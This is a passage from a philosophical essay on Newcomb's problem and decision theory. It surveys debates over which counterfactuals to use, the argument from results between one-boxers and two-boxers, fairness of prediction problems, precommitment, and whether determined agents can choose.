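He had never been comfortable with asking the agent to forget a full box in plain sight. He later found that he had only weakened the assumption that she sees a full box, to "either she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". This has nearly the same effect as removing it, since we already knew that the predictor considers her response to a full box. But the weaker assumption is much easier to defend as part of the same problem. So he replaced "What should I erase?" with "What assumption should I erase or relax?"

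Leong thought that mathematics couldn't answer this new question. He attributed people's sense of which assumptions are natural to relax to social convention. In a later post he looked at how a problem's wording guides them. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" might describe only the actual course of events, or every alternative too. "The box contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" suggests that the amount can vary. If the wording shows which facts hold in every alternative, readers may not need to erase anything. Otherwise the problem is ambiguous, and different readers may be answering different questions.

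In January, Leong had hoped to say which alternatives are right, but he now conceded that part of the answer depends on how people usually read a puzzle. A two-boxer who reads the problem differently would not be making a logical mistake.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor starts with a robot that learns its source code, A, and then does X, believing it could have done Y. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have done Y, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y, but no such world exists. She offers two ways to avoid this problem.

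On the first approach, *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, and it can choose by proving material conditionals about each act. Once it knows that it did X, every conditional that starts with "if the robot did Y" becomes trivially true. Which possibilities are open therefore depends on what someone knows, which makes it hard for one agent to evaluate another's choice. The approach also brings back the five-and-ten problem, and Taylor thinks it probably requires playing chicken.

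On the second, *policy-dependent source code*, the robot would have had different code, B, if it had done Y, and would have seen B, not A, when it looked at its code. Asking what would have happened if it had seen A and then done Y is a mistake, like asking what a two-boxer would have got from a full box in Transparent Newcomb. In both cases, what the agent sees depends on how it will respond.

This second approach solves the five-and-ten problem without playing chicken. A program can still prove that code A takes the $5. But when it considers taking the $10, it supposes that it has some other code, B, to which the proof doesn't apply. The past must then differ too, because the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects these differences to trace back to different initial conditions, random events, or perhaps laws. Her second alternative is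 therefore very close to a timeless-counterfactual.

Demski thought this approach could lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10 while going right would have paid $5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine a program that goes right despite all this experience. The most likely worlds containing such a program may be strange ones, with very different rewards. If going right pays $5 in nine tenths of them and $100 in the rest, its expected value is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $100 = $14.50. This is more than the $10 for going left, so the agent goes right and gets $5.

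Taylor replied that FDT's supposition is even stranger. If an agent goes right when left is obviously better, it is more reasonable to conclude that the agent isn't a perfect maximizer than that a perfect maximizer would go right. This is a fair point about plausibility, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to know what it would get by going right *here*. Demski found Taylor's approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail on cases like his. Taylor has since written that it works less well than she thought. She accepts that it doesn't determine what the alternative code is, so her account also leaves open Leong's question about which f′ to use.

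### What a probability distribution leaves open

Probabilities aren't enough to settle what to hold fixed. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If you had guessed tails instead, the coin would presumably still have landed tails, so you would have been right.

Now consider a third variable, whether your guess matches the coin. If you guess at random, there are four equally likely cases:

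| Guess | Coin | Match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | yes |
| heads | tails | no |
| tails | heads | no |
| tails | tails | yes |

Suppose you guess heads and a fair coin lands tails. Your guess is independent of how the coin lands, and also of whether the guess and the coin match. If you had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails if we hold its result fixed, but heads if we hold the mismatch fixed. The second answer is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. We reject it because we know that a guess has no causal effect on the coin.

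Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the act is independent of *whether the prediction is right*, but not of the prediction itself. A two-boxer holds the prediction fixed, and a one-boxer in effect holds its accuracy fixed. Both assign the same joint probabilities to acts and predictions.

We can appeal to a causal model for coins and boxes, though one-boxers dispute that it settles the matter. We have no agreed model for logical facts. An agent who is unsure about several mathematical claims can assign probabilities to every combination of them, but this doesn't establish which claims would stay true if one of them were different. An agent using FDT needs this information to work out what else depends on the output of f.

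### Tools made for a purpose

By September 2019, Leong had stopped treating consistent counterfactuals as the only legitimate kind. He argued that because people construct the alternatives to what actually happens, they can define them in more than one way, just as they can decide whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship. It makes more sense to ask which definition is useful for a given question. Consistent counterfactuals are especially useful because they represent the ways the world might be, given what someone knows.

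Leong also saw some use for inconsistent alternatives. Take the list "the mouse is alive, the cat is alive, the cat is dead". If we treat its entries as logical premises, we can derive that the mouse is dead too, but if we just look up the mouse in the list, we find only that it is alive. An agent could use such lists to score options it won't end up taking. Leong couldn't yet explain why anyone should care which inconsistent list scores best, but he withdrew his earlier claim that these lists matter only as stand-ins for consistent alternatives.

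*The Nature of Counterfactuals* (2021) developed this view. Leong described counterfactuals as tools that belong to our picture of the world rather than to the world itself. They are not pure inventions, because evolution shaped the minds that use them.

Leong then noticed a difficulty with comparing ways of constructing counterfactuals, since the comparison itself uses counterfactuals. To show that one way is more useful than another, we imagine what would happen if we adopted each of them, in a range of circumstances that may never arise. He concluded that we can only understand and justify counterfactuals by using them.

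Goodman found a similar circularity decades earlier. We need laws of nature to work out what would have happened if someone had struck a match. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw no obvious way to tell laws from accidental regularities except that laws support counterfactuals. Philosophers dispute that account of laws, so Goodman's circularity may be avoidable. Leong's is harder to avoid, because any judgment that a method would be useful relies on a counterfactual comparison between using it and not using it.

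Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best discussion of this idea. The winner, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), by the LessWrong user tailcalled, argued that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and their fates depend on real causes. In actual history, creatures that reasoned badly about what would happen left fewer descendants. This argument explains well why we have counterfactuals, but it helps less with f′, because explaining how we came to imagine alternatives doesn't determine which alternative to imagine when a predictor has modeled our choice.

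In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), Leong accepts the circularity. He uses an example from Stephen Casper, who imagines someone outside the universe using causal decision theory to choose the source code for an agent inside it, and argues that this person should choose an agent that follows FDT. If causal decision theory is mistaken, it seems odd to trust its recommendation. Leong answers that we have to start with some way of reasoning and can then use it to find a better one, adjusting our principles and judgments until they agree. He calls this a plausible way to handle the circularity but doesn't claim it is the best.

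The process doesn't have to lead to the conclusion Leong wants. A causal decision theorist can agree that Casper's outsider should build a one-boxer, just as she would commit herself to one-boxing before a scan. She can still take both boxes if she has made no such commitment.

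## Judging agents or judging acts

A causal decision theorist who would build a one-boxer but take both boxes herself uses two standards. She judges possible agents by how well they would do, and her own act by what it would cause given her present situation. Many one-boxers think that how well agents do should determine both which agent to build and how to act.

Leong named these standards in his 2018 post on the lever game. A choice is *holistically-optimal* if the agents who are disposed to make it do best, and *point-optimal* if it gives the best outcome when we change only the act. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is holistically-optimal and two-boxing is point-optimal. Leong argued that we should care about good outcomes regardless of how an agent gets them, and half-seriously proposed renaming the subject "Winning Theory". He wrote that a two-boxer gains $1,000 because of her decision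 but misses out on $1,000,000 because of who she is, and asked why she should treat the two amounts differently.

### The argument from results

One-boxers have long put this to two-boxers as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? As an argument, it has four steps:

1. People who take one box end up richer, on average, than people who take both. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, the averages are $900,000 and $101,000.
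2. Anyone facing the boxes can know this before choosing.
3. We should judge a decision rule by how its followers fare.
4. So a rule that recommends one box is better than a rule that recommends two, and the agent should follow it.

Two-boxers can accept the first two claims. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), infer from them that causal decision theory commits its followers to an option they can foresee will do worse. The dispute is over step 3. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out that judging a choice by its expected return, using the probability of a full box *given* that choice, restates evidential decision theory. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and supposedly the best explanation is that they choose more rationally.

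Yudkowsky defends something like step 3 in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, under the slogan "Rational agents should WIN". He would find out which agents leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable, rather than first deciding what is reasonable and then asking whether reasonable people do well. In his higher-stakes version of the problem, your daughter has a disease that is 90 percent fatal, the transparent box holds a serum with a 20 percent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 percent chance. Yudkowsky expects you to wish that the "reasonable" choice were to take one box, and thinks you should then revise your idea of what is reasonable. He concedes that this is not a conclusive criticism of causal decision theory.

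### Different people, different boxes

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million there when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's 1978 moral that someone who predicts behavior well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before the choice and the irrationality doesn't cause it.

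Wells supports this reply with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer only because of his eyes, and he gives up $1,000 a month by taking only one box. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains and fills the box for anyone with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, Wells thinks this property explains the one-boxers' wealth, just as eye color explains Blue's.

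One-boxers can reply that Green's eyes would be green whichever boxes he was disposed to take. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, because someone who knows his own eye color learns nothing about the box from his choice. The neural property, by contrast, helps lead people to choose as they do. A point-counterfactual still holds that property fixed, while a timeless-counterfactual changes it.

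Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* sets out the two comparisons in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. They imagine playing a great many times against the 90 percent predictor.

| | How often the box is full | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The games Erica faces | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| The games Chloe faces | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

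Erica compares the $900,000 she will make in her games with the $101,000 Chloe will make in hers. Chloe compares the two amounts within a row, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. Both calculations are correct. Erica's comparison lets the contents of the boxes vary with the agent, as a timeless-counterfactual does, while Chloe's holds them fixed, as a point-counterfactual does. Step 3 supports one-boxing only for someone who already thinks Erica's comparison is the one that matters, and Chloe's complaint that Erica's comparison is unfair will convince only someone who already prefers Chloe's.

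Lewis regretfully called this a standoff. He had hoped both sides could agree that a predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who openly leaves the million only for people who choose what *evidential* decision theory calls irrational. If the theory recommends one box, the million goes to two-boxers, so taking both boxes is good news and the theory recommends that instead. If it recommends both boxes, the million goes to one-boxers, so it recommends one. If it rates the options equally, neither is irrational and there is never a million, so it recommends taking both for the extra $1,000. Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor can exist.

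An evidential decision theorist can therefore never be in Lewis's position of knowing that the riches are reserved for people who disobey her theory. This isn't much of an argument for the theory, because it ranks acts by how strongly they correlate with good results and so is bound to do well when somebody announces a large reward for a particular choice.

Ahmed (2019) also attacks Lewis's reply directly in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calling it the "opportunity defence". In a Frankfurt case, someone acts of her own accord, unaware that a bystander would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that she had no opportunity to act otherwise can't use this defence in Newcomb's problem.

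### Envy and fair problems

Joyce has a character called Rachel make the two-boxer's reply. Her friend Irene took one box and is now rich. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but she is wishing for the options Irene had. She still thinks Irene should have taken the extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky objects that Rachel envies only a choice, which she could have made herself, and his advice is "Just do the act you envy." He agrees that it would be unfair to reward people for a gene. It would also be unfair to reward only those who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, and not those who pick the same option for another reason. Omega fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning, so it is unfair in neither way.

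We can call a problem *fair* if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or is predicted to do. Newcomb's problem is fair and Bluecomb isn't. This distinction is a good answer to the complaint that Omega arbitrarily favors irrational people, because Omega rewards a predicted act, and whether that act is irrational is the question at issue. It is less useful as advice to Rachel, because she would leave with nothing if she did what Irene did and the prediction stayed the same. A two-boxer will therefore say that Rachel envies Irene's full box rather than her choice.

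Wells uses a stricter standard, which requires agents to have an *equal opportunity* to succeed. Their circumstances, meaning whatever lies outside their control, must not systematically favor one group. Newcomb's problem fails this test if an earlier prediction counts as a circumstance. The original disagreement is about whether it should count, so neither standard of fairness resolves it.

### Wealth received and wealth created

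Chloe wants to keep some connection between rationality and riches. After several failed attempts to define that connection, she settles on the wealth a choice creates, compared with what the other option would have brought in the same games. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 a game and one-boxing destroys $1,000. She compares Erica to an investor who inherited a fortune and then managed it badly.

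This measure has a drawback, which Erica illustrates with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Erica takes Y and gets $20, while Chloe takes X and averages $10. Chloe defends her choice by saying that she wastes only $10, since Y would have given her $20. Erica, she says, wastes $70, since X would have given Erica $90 on average. Erica finds this silly, because she can count on having twice as much money, and they part without agreeing.

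*Two-boxing is irrational* offers a reason to side with Erica. A two-boxer who has made up his mind expects to find the opaque box empty. He can't say that he is taking both boxes to get the most money, because he believes that one-boxers get more. His only aim seems to be to get more than he *would* if he took one box. The paper argues that such an aim can justify an act only if it also gives the agent an aim he can state without "would". For example, a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made from a deal. If the rival would have made $1 million, the businessman has the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer's aim gives him only the plain aim of getting more than nothing. This is no reason to take both boxes, since all the evidence suggests that one-boxers get more than nothing too.

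A two-boxer could reply that he has another plain aim, to get the contents of both boxes. Erica would ask why he wants that, when people who achieve it usually have less money than people who don't. He would probably have to answer that the contents of both boxes are more than he would otherwise have had, and he must then reject the principle about aims.

### Problems in which evidential decision theory does worse

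Another way to break the tie would be to find a problem where causal decision theorists get rich and their critics don't. Frank Arntzenius proposed one, but Ahmed and Price called it subtly incoherent. Wells agrees that it fails and offers his own problem, in which a fair coin toss gives everyone an equal opportunity.

The coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, whom we can treat as perfect, has foreseen which she will do and set a light:

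- If the box contains the check and she was going to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and she was going to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the light is on or off at random.

She can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose an agent who follows evidential decision theory sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would prove that it contains the check, for a sure gain of $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one in three chance of the invoice and be worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667, and taking the box for free would prove that it contains the invoice, for a loss of $4,000. So she would pay for the box whether the light was on or off. Foreseeing this, she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist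 looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells's example can be turned into four decision problems, and that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal decision theorists in all of them. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's complaint that the two agents face different choices at the start, because each expects something different of her later self. Weatherson points out that this complaint would also undermine the original argument, because in Newcomb's problem the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

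Weatherson has an example that avoids the complaint. You see how a fair coin lands and say "up" or "down". A demon, who has predicted what you would say on heads and on tails but can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. If what you say tells the demon nothing, it guesses at random. Your payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin | You say | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
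| Heads | up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" on heads. On tails, evidential decision theory recommends "down", because people who say it can expect 44, compared with an average of 34 for "up". But giving different answers on heads and tails tells the demon how the coin landed, so people who follow evidential decision theory average (40 + 44)/2 = 42. Gallow's theory, which is Chloe's final proposal for choices between two options, recommends "up" on tails as well. The demon then has to guess how the coin landed, and the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

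Weatherson argues that almost any theory does better than almost any other in some problem, so doing better in one problem proves little. He doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct, since its followers do worse in Newcomb's problem. Which theory does better can even depend on an irrelevant payoff. If we lower the 400 to anything below 60, evidential decision theory does better, although the two theories differ only about tails and the 400 is a payoff for heads.

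These examples count against evidential decision theorists who use the argument from results, but not against every one-boxer who uses it. Someone who compares complete policies before seeing the light or the coin will take Wells's box for free and always say "up" to Weatherson's demon. She does as well as the causal decision theorist in both cases and still gets the million in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson leaves open whether such people may use the argument, but he thinks their theories have other problems, especially when a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

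Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, suggests that intuitions about cases won't settle the dispute either. Causey, one of two professors in his play, keeps putting his finger into outlets that scan people's brains to predict whether they will touch them. If an outlet predicts a touch, it gives a shock to anyone who touches it and a slightly worse one to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock, and plays a pleasant tune if touched. Touching is therefore always better by the point rule, but Causey gets a shock every time, while the cats and first-year students who leave the outlets alone don't get any.

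His colleague Evidentia is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's good. If a device in the ceiling predicted that Evidentia would hold back, it gave the visitor twenty shocks last week. The visitor remembers whether the shocks happened, but Evidentia covers her ears because either answer would persuade her not to shoot.

The visitor thinks both professors are crazy. But their choices have the same structure, so a rule that implies one of them chose wrongly will normally imply that the other chose rightly. Elga concludes that our intuitions must be wrong about at least one case, perhaps because we quietly suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary ones. He thinks a full defense of a theory must also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

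### Becoming a one-boxer beforehand

Both sides agree about what to do before the prediction. If a pill would turn you into a one-boxer in time for the scan, then even under the point rule you should take it, and the same goes for any other commitment that affects the prediction. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expects that a two-boxing AI that can rewrite its own code will turn itself into a one-boxer if it foresees meeting Omega.

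Causal decision theorists still recommend taking two boxes to anyone who hasn't taken the pill. Causal decision theory can thus recommend that people stop following it, which may seem suspicious, but Wells observes that evidential decision theory does this too. In his coin problem, evidential decision theory would recommend binding oneself to act like a causal decision theorist.

Arguments from commitment also support conclusions that some one-boxers don't want. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favored one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both. In Gallow's dialogue, a player called Fred sees the million and still leaves the $1,000 behind. Erica, who saw an empty box and took the $1,000, thinks Fred chose badly even though he ended up richer. She says their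 results aren't comparable because they had different evidence. Leong's judgment about Transparent Newcomb favors Fred and fits better with the idea that we should judge a choice by how well the people who make it fare.

In a 2018 post, Leong tried to close the gap between becoming a one-boxer and acting like one. He argued that determinism makes everyone precommitted to whatever they end up doing. The commitment can be explicit, or it can be implicit and might consist of goals they haven't yet put into words or a reasoning mistake they are bound to make. People with an implicit commitment discover it when they think the problem over in front of the boxes. Even a sudden change of mood doesn't free them from it, because a predictor who knew what would cause the mood would have taken it into account.

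Leong is right that nobody needs to make a vow if the predictor is good enough. If an argument persuades someone at the last minute to take one box, she was always going to find it persuasive, and the million will be there. (He adds that ordinary human predictors could miss this, so people facing them may still need an explicit commitment.) But an implicit precommitment can't replace the pill in the argument. Causal decision theorists recommend the pill because taking it is an act that influences the prediction. Someone already at the boxes can't choose which implicit precommitment the predictor saw. A two-boxer can agree that the opaque box is empty because she was always going to take both, and still say that taking only the empty box would have been worse. To show that she chose badly, Leong has to compare her with someone who had a different precommitment, which is the timeless-counterfactual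 she rejects.

### What Leong withdrew

Leong had hoped the lever game would expose the exact flaw in the case for two-boxing, but he now says it doesn't show which decision theory is better. The standoff suggests this is because the left lever is the better choice only if we compare agents with different makeups. He still favors one-boxing, but he refers readers to his later posts for the argument.

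He still thinks the game shows why people should care about their uncertainty between theories, since pulling the left lever loses nothing even if the timeless rule is wrong. The same reasoning can also apply to Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing does lose money under the point rule. Suppose an agent weights the dollar advantage each rule assigns to an act by her credence in that rule. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is $999,000 better under the timeless rule and only $1,000 worse under the point rule, so even someone who is 99 percent sure of causal decision theory would take one box. This calculation assumes that a dollar of advantage counts equally under both rules. A causal decision theorist may reject that assumption, because under her own rule nothing she does could gain her the $999,000.

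## Can an agent choose if its choice is already determined?

Every decision rule tells an agent to pick the best of several options. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature lead to only one of them, so it isn't obvious that she has a choice. *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* starts with a student who has this worry. He can study for Friday's test or go to the beach. He believes that the universe is deterministic and that his result has therefore been settled since the start of time, so he concludes that he may as well not study.

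We can write out his argument in four steps:

1. The past and the laws determine either that I pass or that I fail.
2. If they determine that I pass, I will pass whether or not I study.
3. If they determine that I fail, I will fail whether or not I study.
4. So studying is a waste of effort.

Step 1 follows from determinism, but steps 2 and 3 don't. Suppose the past determines that he studies all week, learns the material and passes. The result was settled in advance, but his studying was part of what caused it, and he might well have failed if he had gone to the beach. Determinism settles which course of events happens, but "whether or not I study" also covers a course of events that doesn't happen.

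As in the earlier version of the argument, the student ignores the possibility that he will pass only if he studies, and determinism gives him no reason to ignore it. Going to the beach is worse than studying under both kinds of counterfactual.

So an act can matter even if the past determines it. But this doesn't imply that the student is able to perform either act, or that weighing them counts as choosing.

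### Choosing as a procedure

Salamon's next post after the one about Joe describes what a deterministic agent does when it chooses. She calls the procedure a could/would/should algorithm:

1. List some alternative acts, which are the things the agent "could" do.
2. Estimate the payoff the agent "would" get from each.
3. Perform the act with the highest estimate, which is what the agent "should" do.

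An entirely deterministic chess program can work this way, by listing possible moves and comparing them. "It could move the bishop" means that the bishop move is on its list, not that its move is still undetermined. The comparison helps produce the move, and without it the program would often move differently, and usually worse.

Salamon offers this as a puzzle more than a solution. We could build such an algorithm around any list of acts and any made-up payoffs, so we still need to know what makes an estimate of what "would" happen a good one. The agent will perform only one act, so the estimates for the other acts seem to concern something impossible. Salamon therefore rejects the natural answer that the agent has several real options and that good estimates are accurate about what each would lead to.

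A commenter objected that even a pebble fits the description, if we say that it considers every path and gives a low score to those that break the laws of physics. Another replied that a chess computer contains physical representations of its alternatives, while a pebble doesn't. This is a good answer to the pebble objection, but representing an act isn't enough to make it an option. Someone who doesn't know that her door is locked may compare leaving the room with staying, though she can't leave.

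We can exclude the locked door by requiring that the agent would perform the act if its reasoning ranked that act highest. Joe meets this condition for both acts, since he would have taken one box if his reasoning had favored it. But the condition is itself a counterfactual, so the procedure can't explain "could" without relying on one. The condition also leaves open what Omega would have predicted. An agent can run the same procedure with point-counterfactuals in the "would" step and take both boxes, or with timeless-counterfactuals and take one.

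### One world or several

Leong answers the student by separating two views of the world. "Raw reality" is the world as it is, with one act and one outcome. "Augmented reality" adds alternatives that we construct, and the student has a choice only in this view. In the comments, Leong compares the views to two computer functions. The first returns a set with a single member, either "study and pass" or "beach and fail", though we don't know which. The second returns a set with both. The student takes the single outcome from the first set and assumes it belongs to every act in the second.

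In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong prefers to say that agents *implement* decisions, because "making" one suggests that nothing settled it beforehand. He returned to the subject in 2022 in *Decisions*, with three claims that can't all be true:

- Nothing determines our choices before we make them.
- When we choose, the past and present are fixed independently of the choice.
- Each state of the brain leads to only one choice.

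Several open choices would require several different brain states, but the second claim fixes the brain state. Leong rejects the first claim. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't lead to one-boxing, because a two-boxer can also reject the first claim and keep the second.

Leong therefore needs a further argument for letting the past vary. He argues that in Newcomb's problem we have to carry at least some consequences of a different choice back into the past, and he carries back all of them because he sees no obvious way to carry back only some. Functional decision theory tries to carry back only some, since it changes the prediction but holds the lesion fixed. Leong admits that his argument isn't conclusive. He also finds it unclear whether two alternatives can be compared fairly when the boxes' contents differ between them, since the agent seems to face a different problem in each.

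Leong then models a choice as an agent outside all the universes picking one of them. In Newcomb's problem, the outsider picks the universe where the inner agent takes one box and finds the million. Leong says we can treat the outsider as simply free, even though critics may object that the outsider's choice also needs explaining, because the outsider belongs to neither timeline and Omega doesn't predict it. He doubts that we could eliminate this everyday idea of choice, because we would have to use it to decide what to replace it with.

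The reply stops the regress, but it doesn't show that Joe should reason like the outsider. The outsider chooses between two histories of the universe, including what Omega predicts in each. Joe is inside one of those histories, and a two-boxer will say that Joe chooses only what to do with the boxes he finds there.

### What "should" means when only one act is possible

Leong's *Reference Post* (2020) defines a *trivial decision problem* as one where the agent has only one option. The natural answer to "What should she do?" is "The only thing she can". Transparent Newcomb is an example if read literally. Leong accepts in the discussion of *Open-Box Newcomb's Problem* that the agent must then take one box. More generally, a problem is trivial whenever it specifies both the world and the agent perfectly.

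This definition covers two different situations. In a deterministic world, only one act is compatible with all the facts, and this is true of every agent, including the student. This kind of triviality doesn't interfere with his deliberation, because he can't use a fact he doesn't have. In Transparent Newcomb, only one act is compatible with what the agent knows.

"The only thing she can" is poor advice because it would make every act correct. Joe should take both boxes if a complete description of him implies that he does, and he should burn them unopened if it implies that instead.

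People criticize acts that were bound to happen. A programmer who has read a chess program's code may know that the program will lose its queen on the next move, and can still call the move a blunder. She means that another legal move would have left the program in a better position. We can therefore say what even a fully specified agent should do, but only if we have alternatives to compare with what it does. The rules of chess supply those alternatives, and people rarely argue about them, but in Newcomb's problem, whether Joe blundered depends on which kind of counterfactual we use.

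Leong thinks both perspectives are legitimate as long as we don't mix them. We can describe what happens without including alternatives, and then add them to judge the decision.

### Learning which world is actual

The LessWrong commenter shminux thinks we can do without the second perspective. In his view, an agent discovers which of various possible worlds she is in, and making a decision doesn't change the world, except in the mind of an observer. He told Leong that timeless-counterfactuals are just possible worlds, and that point-counterfactuals are mental errors because they don't correspond to any possible world.

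A commenter under Leong's 2021 post applied the same idea to the student. The commenter argued that we can calculate which kind of student passes, and which kind of agent gets a million from Omega, without mentioning decisions. Leong replied that comparing several possible worlds already introduces counterfactuals, since at most one of those worlds is actual.

They also disagreed about Leong's Evil Genie puzzle, in which you can choose a perfect life or rotten eggs. If you choose the perfect life, there are also many clones of you who are suffering, and each is certain to make the same choice as you. Shminux said that you and the clones only hallucinate that you are choosing, and that we just ask whether the world with the perfect life and the suffering clones is better than the one with the eggs. Leong replied that a clone's decision is no less free than yours, and that you don't know whether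 you are a clone.

This disagreement seems mostly about the word "choose". If you compare the two worlds and the comparison leads you to pick the eggs, you have carried out Salamon's procedure. If the comparison did not affect what you did, it would be hard to see why an agent should make it.

Counting possible worlds doesn't settle whether to take one box or both, either. In the same exchange, shminux pointed out that we observe the world only in broad outline, so many microscopic states fit what we observe. A "different past" is then just another of these states. Dorr's alternatives to small miracles work in much the same way, so a two-boxer can also consider only possible worlds, provided that Omega can miss microscopic details. To get a recommendation, shminux has to say how likely each world is given each act. If he does this in the ordinary evidential way, his agent won't smoke in the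 lesion problem.

### Being able to do otherwise

Many philosophers would say that the student can study *and* can go to the beach, even if determinism is true. This view is called compatibilism. Lewis defended a version of it in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), using the example of his hand resting on his desk. He claimed that he could raise it, although the past and the laws of nature determined that he wouldn't. His opponents answered that he would then have been able to break a law, which nobody can do.

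Lewis replied by distinguishing two abilities:

- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken.
- He was able to break a law.

Lewis accepted that he was able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would be broken, but he denied that he was able to break a law. If he had raised his hand, a small miracle would have occurred just beforehand and led to the movement, but raising his hand would not have broken a law or caused anything else to break one. An ability to throw a stone faster than light would be more incredible, because the throw would cause a law to be broken.

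On this account, Joe is able to take one box, and if he did, Omega's prediction would have been the same. Lewis therefore uses the same counterfactual to explain how Joe can do otherwise and to argue for taking both boxes.

However, a one-boxer can copy Lewis's distinction. She can say that Joe is able to do something such that, if he did it, Omega would have predicted it, but that he is not able to *change* what Omega predicted. This is no stranger than what Lewis says about laws. His distinction explains how determined agents can have abilities, and it works equally well if the past, rather than the laws, would have been different.

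Christian List's *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014) avoids small miracles by distinguishing levels of description. A psychological description of Joe might be that he wants money, has understood the rules and is still thinking. Many arrangements of his atoms fit this description, and some lead to one-boxing and others to two-boxing. His psychological state therefore allows both acts, even though his physical state allows only one. In List's view, "could have done otherwise" is a claim about the psychological level, which is also the level at which we explain people's actions.

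One might object that these possibilities only reflect our ignorance of what the atoms are doing. List replies that we need psychological explanations, so we should take the possibilities in them as seriously as other facts that science describes above the level of atoms.

List's account seems to give different results depending on whether the predictor can make mistakes. If Omega can make mistakes and we include the opaque box's contents in the description of Joe's situation, a full box leaves both acts open to him, and the payoffs he can get are the ones the point rule compares. If the laws and the setup rule out mistakes, only one act is compatible with a full box. Joe then can't do otherwise *given the box's contents*, and we have to leave the contents out of the description to recover his choice. Each act then comes with its own prediction, as it does in a timeless-counterfactual.

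### Does a predictor take away the choice?

In "Decision theory when you can't make decisions" (November 2025), Nina Panickssery claims that you don't choose an act freely if something can predict it better than chance no matter how hard you try to prevent this. On this view, asking what you should choose in Newcomb's problem is as confused as asking what an already wired circuit should choose to output.

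Suppose she predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow, and you do. This doesn't count against your freedom, because you weren't trying to prove her wrong. But suppose she bets you $100,000 that, over a month, she can predict with more than 75 percent accuracy which side of the bed you will get out of the next day. She thinks that if she succeeds, you weren't choosing the side freely, since even that much money didn't enable you to act at random.

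This example shows that you can't be unpredictable, not that you can't get out on the left. If you decide on the left because your slippers are there, you will get out on the left for that reason. An agent needs to be unpredictable to surprise a predictor, but not to act on the best reasons.

Panickssery says that if you have free will, you can trick the predictor and should take both boxes. If you don't, she says, you have no decision to make and can only hope that you are the sort of person who takes one box. In the comments, she gives similar advice to anyone who is unsure whether they have free will. If an algorithm predetermines your acts, it doesn't matter what you feel you are choosing, and if nothing predetermines them, you should take both boxes.

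The first half of this advice repeats the student's mistake. If an algorithm predetermines your act by weighing arguments, the weighing affects what you do, just as studying affects the student's result. We therefore can't ignore the case in which the act is predetermined and consider only the case in which it isn't.

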